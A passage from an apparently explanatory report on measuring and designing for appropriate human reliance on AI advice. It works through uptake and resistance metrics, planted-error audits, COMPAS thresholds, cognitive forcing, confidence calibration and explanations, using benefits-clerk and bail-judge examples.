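where I is the initial answer, A the advice and F the final answer. If the final answer lies between the other two, the result is the same as with the formula that Rosbach and colleagues used for their pathologists. The measure has no value when the advice matches the initial answer, and for a yes-or-no decision it only records whether the person switched.

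Neither measure takes account of whether the advice was any good. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore split the disagreements according to who was right. Their two measures, which the literature abbreviates as RAIR and RSR, are

uptake of correct advice = switches to correct advice / cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice = 120/160 = 0.75

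and

resistance to wrong advice = correct answers kept / cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice = 30/60 = 0.5.

Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the advice matches the person's first answer, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgment.

An older measure counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. By that measure, the clerk's rate is 70%, because the clerk followed 70 of the system's 100 wrong recommendations. All 70 errors matter to the applicants affected, but the clerk would have made 40 of them anyway. Schemmer's measure shows how often the system led the clerk astray. It counts only the 60 cases the clerk would have got right alone, and the clerk followed the wrong advice in 30 of them, a rate of 50%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found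 that ten used the older approach and ten used Schemmer's, so two papers reporting over-reliance rates of 50% and 70% could describe the same clerk.

Uptake of correct advice and resistance to wrong advice have to be measured together, because a change that improves one often worsens the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to more uptake than explanations that listed the important features, but to less resistance than no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise. A combined score can hide this trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance, a score that covers both correct and wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no measurable change in how often people overrode wrong advice (37.7% of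 cases with explanations and 40.0% without), and the researchers caution against concluding that people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

Adding uptake and resistance gives a quick check of whether a clerk can tell good advice from bad. A clerk who cannot will switch equally often in disagreements whether the system is right or wrong, and the sum will be 1. This clerk switches in 75% of disagreements when the system is right and 50% when it is wrong, which gives a sum of 1.25, so some of the clerk's doubts are well founded.

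### Finding out what the person would have decided

All of these measures except the agreement rate require a person's unaided judgment. Researchers usually get it by having people answer before seeing the AI's advice, as the clerk did, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did so at least in part. This method links each final decision to a first answer, so researchers can see who changed their answer, what it was before, and on which case.

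Asking people to decide before they see the advice also changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their own first guess, which would make the system look less influential than it is. They add that many real jobs include no independent human decision before the advice arrives. A clerk who normally opens a file and sees "refuse" at the top of the screen may never form a view at all. Making that clerk answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. The test therefore measures a more careful process than the one in daily use.

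Fogliato and colleagues asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw a tool's prediction immediately, and others saw it only after making their own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed the data and found that people who answered first followed the tool at closer to the ideal rate but were slightly worse at choosing which predictions to follow.

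Asking people to answer before they see the advice has another problem, because people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to advice. Researchers can account for this with a comparison group that answers twice and never sees the system. The pathology experiment had no such group.

The other method is to randomise who gets advice, as the researchers did with judges in Utah and Dane County. Suppose that clerks who see the system's recommendations and clerks who don't each decide 1,000 comparable applications. Where the system is right, which is in 900 cases, the clerks without advice make 740 correct decisions and those with advice 860. Where it is wrong, the figures are 60 and 30. Then

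uptake = (860 − 740) / (900 − 740) = 0.75,

resistance = 30/60 = 0.5.

These match the earlier results, and no one had to write down a first answer. But the calculation works only if the advice never pushes anyone away from the answer it recommends. Suppose that clerks abandon 35 correct answers because of bad recommendations, but also catch five of their own mistakes because the recommendations look odd. The advised group still has 60 − 35 + 5 = 30 correct decisions, so the calculation gives a resistance of 0.5 when the true value is 25/60, or 0.42. Randomisation measures only the net effect on a group, so it cannot identify the individual applicants whose cases the system decided.

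The comparison group may not be fully unaided, because clerks who have worked with a system for a year know roughly what it would recommend even when its output is withheld. An organisation that wants to know how its process works should still randomise whether the output is shown, because this leaves the ordinary sequence of work unchanged. Having people answer before they see the output is more useful on a smaller sample, to find out in which kinds of case they then give up their own answer.

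### Planted errors

The most important measure is the share of the system's errors that people catch, and it is hardest to estimate when the system is accurate. Suppose a system errs in 1% of cases. An audit of 500 applications will contain about five errors. If the clerk catches three of them, the catch rate is 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%, so the clerk might miss most errors or hardly any. With 60 caught out of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. To collect 100 naturally occurring errors, the organisation would have to check some 10,000 applications and find the errors that everyone involved had missed.

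Alternatively, the organisation can plant errors. It takes closed files with well-established answers, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and mixes them into the normal workload. It must then stop the resulting decisions from reaching real applicants. Laboratory researchers do much the same. Skitka, for example, built failures into her monitoring aid.

It is better to keep the planted errors rare. If a tenth of the recommendations are suddenly wrong, staff will notice and start checking, and the test will measure a vigilance that disappears when the test ends. If 25 clerks each see four planted errors among 400 cases, the test yields 100 judgments of planted errors at an error rate of 1%. Because clerks differ, the result is somewhat less certain than if 100 unrelated people had judged one error each.

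The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones. Staff will catch an absurd recommendation far more often than a plausible one based on outdated income data, so a high score on absurd errors would be falsely reassuring. The test also needs difficult cases with correct advice, because otherwise a clerk who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

It can be unclear what counts as an error in text from a language model. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that an answer may be partly correct and that some questions have no agreed right answer. Uptake and resistance have no obvious meaning for a draft that is sound in four paragraphs and wrong in the fifth. A tester can plant one definite mistake, such as a wrong date or a nonexistent rule, and count how often readers catch it. But this doesn't show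 whether the draft's framing led readers to a conclusion they would not otherwise have reached.

### Influence among clinicians

Campagner and colleagues applied measures of this kind to four medical studies in which clinicians answered before seeing the AI's advice. In three of the studies, the AI was simulated and deliberately set to be right only 70% or 80% of the time. They report totals of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but their descriptions of the studies add up to 314 clinicians and about 13,900 judged cases.

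Their *influence index* is the change in agreement after people see the advice, adjusted for chance:

influence index = agreement of the final decision with the AI − agreement of the first decision with the AI.

The adjustment matters because some agreement happens by chance. If half of the clerk's answers and half of the system's are yes, chance produces 50% agreement. The clerk's final agreement of 93% then becomes (0.93 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.86, the initial 78% becomes 0.56, and the index is 0.30.

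| | Endoscopy videos | Spine X-rays | Heart traces (ECG) | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Switches to the AI's answer, of all cases | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Wrong advice: odds of giving in against holding firm | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Correct advice: odds of refusing against accepting | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |

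Agreement with the AI was highest for the endoscopy videos and almost ten points lower for the X-rays, but the AI influenced the X-ray readers about twice as much. Most of the agreement in the endoscopy study existed from the start.

These clinicians had more trouble accepting good advice than refusing bad advice. Across the four studies, when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected it about a third of the time (uptake). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer more than 80% of the time (resistance). This is substantial evidence of under-reliance among professionals. But answering first may make people stick to their answers, and clinicians have good reason to be wary of an AI that is wrong in every fourth or fifth case.

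Some of the numbers are less reliable than they look. The X-ray result comes from 84 decisions, made by seven people who each judged 12 images. In the MRI study, the combined influence index and the combined figure for giving in to wrong advice are both lower than in every subgroup the paper lists, which is hard to explain. Campagner and colleagues also write that a value of 1 for the wrong-advice ratio means zero resistance, but by their formula it means resistance of one half, as in the clerk example.

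They also propose a score for *appropriate influence*, which compares how well people handled advice with how well they would have done by chance. The score was negative for three of the four studies, and −0.59 for the MRI readers. I would not take this to mean that radiologists handle advice worse than chance. The chance comparison assumes that people's confidence always rises or falls after they see the advice, but it often stays the same. A radiologist who is correct and already certain gets no credit when the AI agrees.

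### When following the system is the right policy

None of the measures so far addresses the objection that it is reasonable to defer to a better judge. The system is the better judge here, with 90% accuracy compared with the clerk's 80%.

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, mixes up two failings. A person can follow the system too often or too rarely overall, or follow it at a sensible rate but on the wrong cases. They separate the two by comparing real people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same file, the person's first answer and the system's advice, and makes the best possible choice between the two answers.

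Suppose that each of the clerk's files contains a clue as to who is right. The ideal decision-maker would then reach R = 96%, failing only in the 40 cases where both answers are wrong. The baseline is what one gets by always following the better of the two, here the system, at 90%. The available gain is therefore Δ = 6 points. Now restrict the ideal decision-maker to the clerk's own rate of reliance, which is 150 of the 220 disagreements. Choosing those 150 perfectly gives Rᵐ = 95%. The clerk's actual performance is B = 89%. So

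reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ = (96 − 95)/6 = 0.17,

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ = (95 − 89)/6 = 1.

Six of the seven points the clerk loses come from picking the wrong cases, so a course that teaches the clerk to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would not address the main problem.

If the files instead contained no clues to distinguish the 60 cases where only the clerk is right from the 160 where only the system is, the best policy would be to follow the system in all 220. The clerk's resistance would then be zero, but that would not be a bias. Schemmer and colleagues also accept that people should always follow a system that performs better on average if its errors are random and undetectable.

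The objection therefore holds only for some jobs, depending on what the person can find out. The students in Skitka's flight simulator had an accurate gauge on the same screen, so those who followed a wrong instruction could have avoided the error by reading the gauge. An organisation can estimate how much accuracy people could add by giving experienced staff a sample of disagreements and plenty of time, then counting the system errors they can identify from the file. If they find almost none, the clerk's final say adds little accuracy, and any case for keeping it has to rest on something else, such as responsibility to the applicant.

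The clerk overrode the system 70 times and was right 30 times. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding is worthwhile only when the clerk is right more than half the time, so these overrides did slightly more harm than good. But if refusing a family in need is much worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify, the 30 correct overrides could still outweigh the 40 wrong ones. Guo and colleagues therefore measure losses in payoffs rather than just counting decisions.

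Guo and colleagues' re-analysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows why it is useful to separate how often people follow an AI from whether they follow it on the right questions. Participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Together, they did better than either alone, but Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more than they ideally should have, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions.

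The ideal is hard to estimate because every question is different, so the data can't show how often the AI would be right on many identical questions. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the correct choice as fully knowable, which exaggerates how much people could have gained. They report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. Their method also works only for a choice between two answers, so it doesn't cover a clerk who sets an amount and can pick something in between.

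### Do people and systems do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of the older research, uses the same baseline as Guo's framework, which is the person or the AI alone, whichever does better. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than this baseline. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed greater gains. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both. Where the AI alone was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

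The clerk fits this pattern because 89% falls between 80% and 90%. But such a shortfall does not always mean that people handled the advice badly. Guo and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by combining the human answers with the AI's.

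In the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians reading heart traces were right in 56% of cases before seeing any advice, and the simulated AI was right in 70%. The reported improvement in the clinicians' odds of being right, by a factor of 1.61, implies a final accuracy of about 67%, a large gain that still left them slightly behind the AI. The MRI radiologists started at 79%, with an AI at 80%, and by the same calculation finished at about 80%. Two equally good judges who make different mistakes should be able to do better than that together, but the radiologists rarely changed their answers.

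Such studies of professionals are still unusual. In Raees and Papangelis's review, which covers research up to 2025, 20 of the 22 experiments tested lay people or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. About half of the 22 papers acknowledge that their participants did tasks outside their expertise or with little at stake.

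## Choosing what the system says and when it says it

The clerk in the benefits example saw only a recommendation. An organisation can change the form and timing of a system's output without changing the underlying prediction.

### From a probability to an instruction

Suppose a tool estimates a 35% chance that a defendant will commit a new offence before trial. It could show the judge only the evidence, such as two missed hearings and an old conviction, and let the judge estimate the risk. It could also show its own estimate, "35%", or a recommendation, "detain". If its designer has set cut-offs at 30% and 60%, it could instead show "medium", which groups this defendant with someone at 58% and separates them from someone at 29%.

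To get from 35% to "detain", someone has to decide how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let c₁ be the cost of jailing a harmless person and c₂ the cost of releasing someone who then offends. At risk p, detention is the better choice when

p × c₂ > (1 − p) × c₁, or p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

Suppose a tool predicts a 35% chance that a defendant will commit a new offence if released. If a new offence and a needless detention are equally bad, the threshold for detention is 1/2 and the tool should recommend release. If a new offence is twice as bad, the threshold is 1/3 and the tool should recommend detention. Labelling the risk "high" involves a similar but less visible judgment, because someone has to decide where "high" begins.

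The form of the output also affects how closely people check it. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on Parasuraman and Manzey's review, write that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis.

### The cut-offs in COMPAS

COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that some American courts use, scores defendants from 1 to 10. In its manual, scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores are ranks within a "norm group", so a score of 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of reoffending. The norm group may depend on gender and on whether the people in it had been in prison, in jail or on probation.

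Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2025), in *Code is law*, worked out what would happen if a judge jailed everyone at or above a given score. They used records obtained by the news organisation ProPublica that show which defendants in Broward County, Florida, committed a new crime within two years. The table gives their results for a test sample of 1,440 people. The last row and the totals are calculated from their counts.

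| Rule | Needlessly jailed | Released and reoffended | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail at 4 or above | 577 | 73 | 650 |
| Jail at 7 or above | 239 | 275 | 514 |
| Jail nobody | 0 | 514 | 514 |

(The article treats 4 and 7 as the start of the medium and high bands, one point lower than the manual does, so the figures for the official bands would differ somewhat.)

Exactly half of the 478 people who scored 7 or more committed a new crime within two years, so jailing all of them would produce as many mistakes as jailing none of them. Lowering the cut-off from 7 to 4 would prevent 202 releases that end in a new crime but add 338 needless detentions. A judge who prefers the lower cut-off must therefore think that such a release is at least 1.67 times as bad as a needless detention, but the label "medium" doesn't show this trade-off.

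Engel and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that COMPAS is biased against defendants because a judge seeking the most accurate decisions would jail only people who score 9 or higher. Accuracy treats jailing someone unnecessarily and releasing someone who reoffends as equally bad, and the researchers accept that a legislature may put victims first. The COMPAS manual leaves the threshold to the user, and even for the high band it suggests extended supervision, not jail. Outcomes over two years are also a poor guide to what happens in the few months before a trial.

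Engel and colleagues' complaint about secrecy is more convincing. Whoever draws the bands chooses which mistakes are acceptable, and the researchers want legislatures or courts to make that choice openly. An organisation buying a tool can do something similar by first agreeing how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, then using that judgment to set the cut-off.

### When defying the tool costs extra

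A recommendation can change a judge's decision even when it contains no new information. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a judge for whom a mistake is worse if it goes against the tool's recommendation.

Suppose that wrongly detaining or wrongly releasing someone gives the judge a loss of 1, or 2 if the judge defied the tool's recommendation. Without a recommendation, the judge detains anyone whose risk is above 1/2. If the tool recommends detention, releasing someone at risk p has an expected loss of 2p, and detaining them has an expected loss of 1 − p. These are equal at p = 1/3, so the judge now detains anyone above 1/3. If the tool recommends release, the expected loss is p for releasing and 2(1 − p) for detaining, so the threshold rises to 2/3.

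Here is what happens when the judge puts the risk at 40%:

| Recommendation | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of detaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.6 | Release |
| "Detain" | 0.8 | 0.6 | Detain |
| "Release" | 0.4 | 1.2 | Release |

When the judge's estimate of the chance of a new offence lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the recommendation decides the outcome. The judge keeps formal authority over these cases, but whoever set the tool's threshold effectively decides them. The judge's estimate already takes the recommendation into account, so this pull is in addition to anything the judge has learned from the tool, and it doesn't depend on trust. Under a "detain" recommendation, the judge acts like someone who thinks a new offence is twice as bad as a needless detention.

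McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why defying a recommendation might carry an extra penalty. One is blame, because a doctor who skips a recommended test has more to explain if the patient turns out to be ill. The other is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If people judge outcomes against the recommended action and weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, the model gives the same thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3.

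Judges often risk less blame for jailing someone against the tool's advice than for releasing someone against it, because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. If only releases against advice carry an extra penalty, the judge's threshold for detaining someone falls to 1/3 when the advice is "detain" and stays at 1/2 when it is "release". The tool can then make the judge harsher but not more lenient.

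McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed burden on every override, mistaken or not, such as a form that staff must complete. If completing the form is a third as unpleasant as making a mistake, the thresholds are again 1/3 and 2/3. If it is more unpleasant than making a mistake, people will follow recommendations they know to be wrong.

In this model, adding a recommendation only distorts the decision of a judge who can already see the probability. This favors showing the probability alone, though a doctor may still treat a high score as an instruction to test. When the tool gives only a recommendation, the best recommendation generally differs from the decision the tool should make if it were in charge. If judges are too reluctant to override a "detain" recommendation, the designer should usually have the tool recommend detention less often.

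All of this is theory, and the extra penalty of 1 is an illustration, not a measurement of any real judge. A recommendation that is hard to go against can also be useful. If judges jail more people than the court's policy supports, it may bring them closer to that policy.

### Telling chess players what to do

An alert that a decision matters gives people less information than a recommended action does, and leaves them to work out what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two in an experiment that they describe in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments; in others, it only alerted them that the moment was critical; and in the rest, they had no help.

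Players who saw the best move did better on that move than players who received only an alert. But those shown the move made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the following moves, when they had no help. Players who received an alert slowed down and thought, and they played better afterwards. Both kinds of help improved play over the whole game compared with no help. Alerts gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move, but weaker players gained less from alerts.

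Poulidis and colleagues think that players who received the move put in less effort and were less prepared for what came next. One player admitted getting lazy and trusting the advice without calculating. Another possible explanation is that a chess engine's best move may lead to a position that only an engine can play well. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues make this point about advice in general. The optimal action is optimal assuming the actions after it are too, and people may not manage that. They propose choosing advice that takes into account what the person is likely to do next.

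Outside chess, both explanations could apply to a doctor who starts a recommended treatment, because the doctor has to manage its later stages. Only the loss of effort could apply to a bail judge, who moves on to an unrelated case.

The advice in this experiment was also extremely accurate, so the results concern the side effects of good advice and can't show whether alerts protect people from bad advice. Alerts may lead people to stop looking where none appears, as Skitka's students did with unannounced events. In some jobs, there is also no time to think. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot who has to change course at once to avoid a collision.

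### When the advice arrives

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether people resist wrong advice better if they have to think before they get it. In the experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

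Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation and, in one version, a statement of confidence. The other three designs used cognitive forcing, which required people to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. The table shows how well people identified the main source of carbohydrates.

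| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | (no AI) | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of questions people answered correctly when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

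Cognitive forcing hardly changed overall accuracy, even though it helped people resist wrong advice. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was correct, people were right about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with about 72% when they saw its suggestion at once. This rough calculation suggests that cognitive forcing also made people somewhat less likely to follow correct advice. Whether it is worth using depends on how much worse the AI's errors are than the mistakes its correct advice would have prevented.

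The experiment found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, but with only about 44 people trying each, it could easily have missed one. It gives no basis for choosing between delaying the AI's advice, showing it when people press a button, and asking people for their own answer first.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with cognitive forcing and 3.78 without, and their trust at 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was statistically significant, though people found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). The researchers base their claim on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it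 was wrong.

The benefits were uneven, at least on the harder part of the task, which suggests that a pause helps most when people are able and willing to use it. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient removed and the best replacement chosen) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such effort. Among the others, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the carbohydrates, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

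Research on asking people for their own answer first mostly points the same way. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments by Green and Chen (2019) and, in clinical imaging, by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in which people followed a tool's advice more closely when they saw it at the start than when they gave a provisional judgment first. But Guo's re-analysis of re-arrest predictions found that answering first also made people slightly worse at choosing which advice to follow.

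For most organisations, a first answer still has a practical advantage over a delay because it records people's unaided judgment. A 30-second delay also adds half an hour to the day of someone with 60 cases. But a first answer works only if people take it seriously. Staff who know they can change it a moment later may enter anything to get to the recommendation.

### Direct answers over time

Most of these experiments last less than an hour, and habits take longer to form. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that systems that gave direct answers, instead of helping people to deliberate, were associated with growing reliance. When such a system later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to notice even obvious errors.

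This extends the chess result, because Spatola's participants struggled when the advice went wrong, not only when it stopped. His article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect is or how quickly it develops. The finding is still a good reason to distrust a short pilot project, since direct answers save time from the first day and any loss of vigilance would appear only later. Spatola recommends testing whether users can detect failures after repeated exposure. An organisation that plants errors in the first month should therefore do so again in the sixth and compare the proportion that users catch.

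### Questions in place of advice

A reflection machine asks people about their reasoning instead of giving them an answer. In a bail case, it might ask which fact in the file most strongly supports release, or what would have to be true for detention to be a mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend such systems as a source of "epistemic friction", meaning resistance that slows people down enough to make them examine their beliefs.

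They pair reflection machines with "defeaters", a term from philosophy for information that removes the justification for a belief. The loan officer in their earlier example had a defeater, the knowledge that the AI's training data contained too few gig workers. A system could bring up such a fact when a gig worker applies, so the officer does not have to remember it.

Jovchevski and colleagues predict that these tools will reduce both weak and strong automation bias, but the closest evidence is mixed. Buçinca's designs made people think more, but Skitka's students made just as many errors when every instruction came with the word "Verify". A question that requires a fact from the file would be harder to ignore than one that people can dismiss with one click, which may work no better than the "Verify" label.

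Questions can also steer judges. "Have you considered the two missed hearings?" pushes towards detention, so it is a form of advice. Questions can also discourage overrides if judges have to answer them only when they depart from the recommendation. Each override then takes a fixed amount of extra work, which in McLaughlin and Spiess's model widens the range of cases in which judges follow the recommendation. Asking the same questions in a random sample of cases, whether or not the judge agrees with the tool, avoids that problem.

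### When the system should stay silent

A designer can also withhold advice when it is likely to do more harm than good. Shashikumar and colleagues (2021) trained a system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and to return "I don't know" in some cases. McLaughlin and Spiess show why withholding advice could help even when the system has some useful information.

In one of their examples, a defendant's true risk is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, one from the tool and one from the judge's own observation, with all values equally likely. Wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing someone each carry a loss of 1, so the ideal judge detains when the average is above 1/2. Now suppose that a mistaken release carries an additional loss of 1 if the tool advised detention, and that the tool's number is 0.55, just high enough for it to advise detention.

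The ideal judge would release the 45% of such defendants whose other number is 0.45 or less. The judge who fears defying the tool applies the threshold of 1/3 and releases only 12%. If the tool withholds its number and the judge assumes it is in the middle, the judge releases 50%. The judge therefore makes the wrong choice for 5% of these defendants when the tool withholds its number, compared with 33% when the judge sees it.

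The result reverses when the tool's evidence is strong. If its number is 0.95, the ideal judge releases 5% of defendants, the fearful judge releases none, and a judge who gets no number and assumes 0.5 releases half. Withholding the number therefore makes sense only in borderline cases, and only if the advice distorts decisions, because a judge who felt no pressure to comply would just lose information.

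McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) later tested a related idea with people in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. Participants each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several recommendation algorithms. The researchers had built the most successful one on the assumption that advice changes people's decisions only where they are uncertain. People who used it did better than both people without help and the best algorithm alone, which was far from typical in Vaccaro's review. An online exercise is very different from real hiring, but the result suggests that designers should study where people make mistakes as well as what predicts a good employee.

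The benefits clerk's figures show how an organisation could make this choice. The clerk accepted 75% of the corrections on offer and gave up 50% of correct answers in the face of wrong advice. For any group of cases, let a be the number in which only the clerk is right at first and b the number in which only the system is right. Withholding the advice saves 0.5a correct decisions and loses 0.75b, so it pays when

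0.5a > 0.75b, or a > 1.5b.

Across all 1,000 applications, a is 60 and b is 160, so the clerk should see the advice. But suppose that among self-employed applicants a is 20 and b is 10. Withholding the advice for this group would save ten correct decisions and lose seven or eight. With numbers this small, the organisation would need more cases before acting on the difference. If it did withhold the advice, it would also have to tell the clerk, for example with "no recommendation for self-employed applicants", because a clerk who sees an empty field may think the system found nothing wrong.

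## Showing confidence, reasons, sources and warnings

Designers can show information beside a system's recommendation, such as its confidence, its reasons, the documents it used, or a warning that it makes mistakes. They hope this will lead people to accept more correct advice without also accepting more wrong advice. But anything that merely makes advice more convincing will lead people to accept more of both.

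### Confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the recommendations marked "80%", 80% should be correct, and the same should hold for every other score:

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c.

A calibrated confidence score doesn't always help people find errors. The system in the benefits example is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. If it marks every recommendation "90%", it is calibrated, but the clerk learns nothing about which 100 are wrong. Suppose instead that it marks 800 recommendations "97%" and 200 "62%", and that both scores are accurate. The first group contains 24 errors and the second 76, so the clerk can cover about three quarters of the errors by checking a fifth of the files.

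Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran one of the main experiments on this with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The AI's raw confidence scores for the reviews were badly calibrated, so the researchers corrected them using a separate set of examples. The corrected scores were a good guide to where the AI was wrong. It misjudged eight of the 50 beer reviews, and seven of those were among the 25 where it was least confident. The split was the same for the book reviews.

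People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. They also did better than people alone or the AI alone on the other two tasks. But everyone who had the AI's help also saw its confidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the confidence score from that of the recommendation.

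A percentage on a screen may also be misleading. For the law school questions, the researchers rescaled the AI's two highest scores so that they added up to 100%. If the AI scored four possible answers at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the screen would show 57% for the first, even though the original score implied that this answer was more likely wrong than right. Buyers should ask what the percentage refers to and whether anyone has checked it against results from local cases.

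Language models often express confidence in words, which are harder to calibrate than numbers. One reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%. The model also generates these words the same way as the rest of its answer, so a confident tone may only reflect style. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites research reporting that language models lack the self-knowledge to signal when people should distrust their answers.

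An organisation can measure how reliable a model's answers are when it writes "probably" by having experts check, say, 200 of them. If 140 are right, "probably" means about a 70% chance of being right, give or take six percentage points. If answers with "certainly" are right equally often, the wording doesn't help readers judge which answers are more reliable, and the designer should remove it.

### Explanations

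Bansal and colleagues also tested whether adding explanations to a confidence score made people more accurate. For the reviews, the AI highlighted the words that had most influenced its prediction. In some versions it also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer, and in others one of the researchers chose the passages to highlight. None of these significantly improved accuracy. On the beer reviews, people scored 88% with the AI's basic explanation and 89% with the confidence score alone.

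This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Highlighting one positive sentence, for example, may lead someone to stop reading before the review turns negative.

The law school explanations show why this happens. For correct answers, one of the researchers shortened the explanations in a preparation book to two sentences at most. For each wrong answer, the same researcher wrote a supporting argument in the same tone and at similar length. Participants therefore always saw a competent argument for the AI's answer, and could not judge whether the answer was right from the presence of an argument.

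The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people did about 5% better with an explanation than with the AI's confidence alone. The researchers suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for both answers only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting an answer helps only if the person can find a better one. User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether explanations improve accuracy. For beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the researcher's version of these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

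In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos (2022) argues that people decide strategically whether an explanation is worth reading. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied on the AI.

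This fits the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when the expected loss from an error exceeds the effort of checking. Suppose that solving a maze takes 60 seconds, the AI is wrong one time in five, and a mistake is as bad as losing 100 seconds. The expected loss from accepting the AI's answer unchecked is 20 seconds, so solving the maze again to check it is not worthwhile. But if the AI explains its answer by drawing the route, someone can check in ten seconds whether the line goes through a wall. Checking is then worthwhile because it takes less time than the expected loss.

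The same reasoning may explain Bansal's results. Highlighting a sentence in a review doesn't save much work, because participants had to read the rest to know whether the sentence was representative, and the whole judgment took them only about 17 seconds. An argument for a law school answer can be as hard to assess as the question itself. In a benefits case, a short explanation such as "income over the limit in March", with a link to the payslip, would be more useful than a paragraph of reasoning about the applicant's finances.

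### Do explanations make people abandon correct answers?

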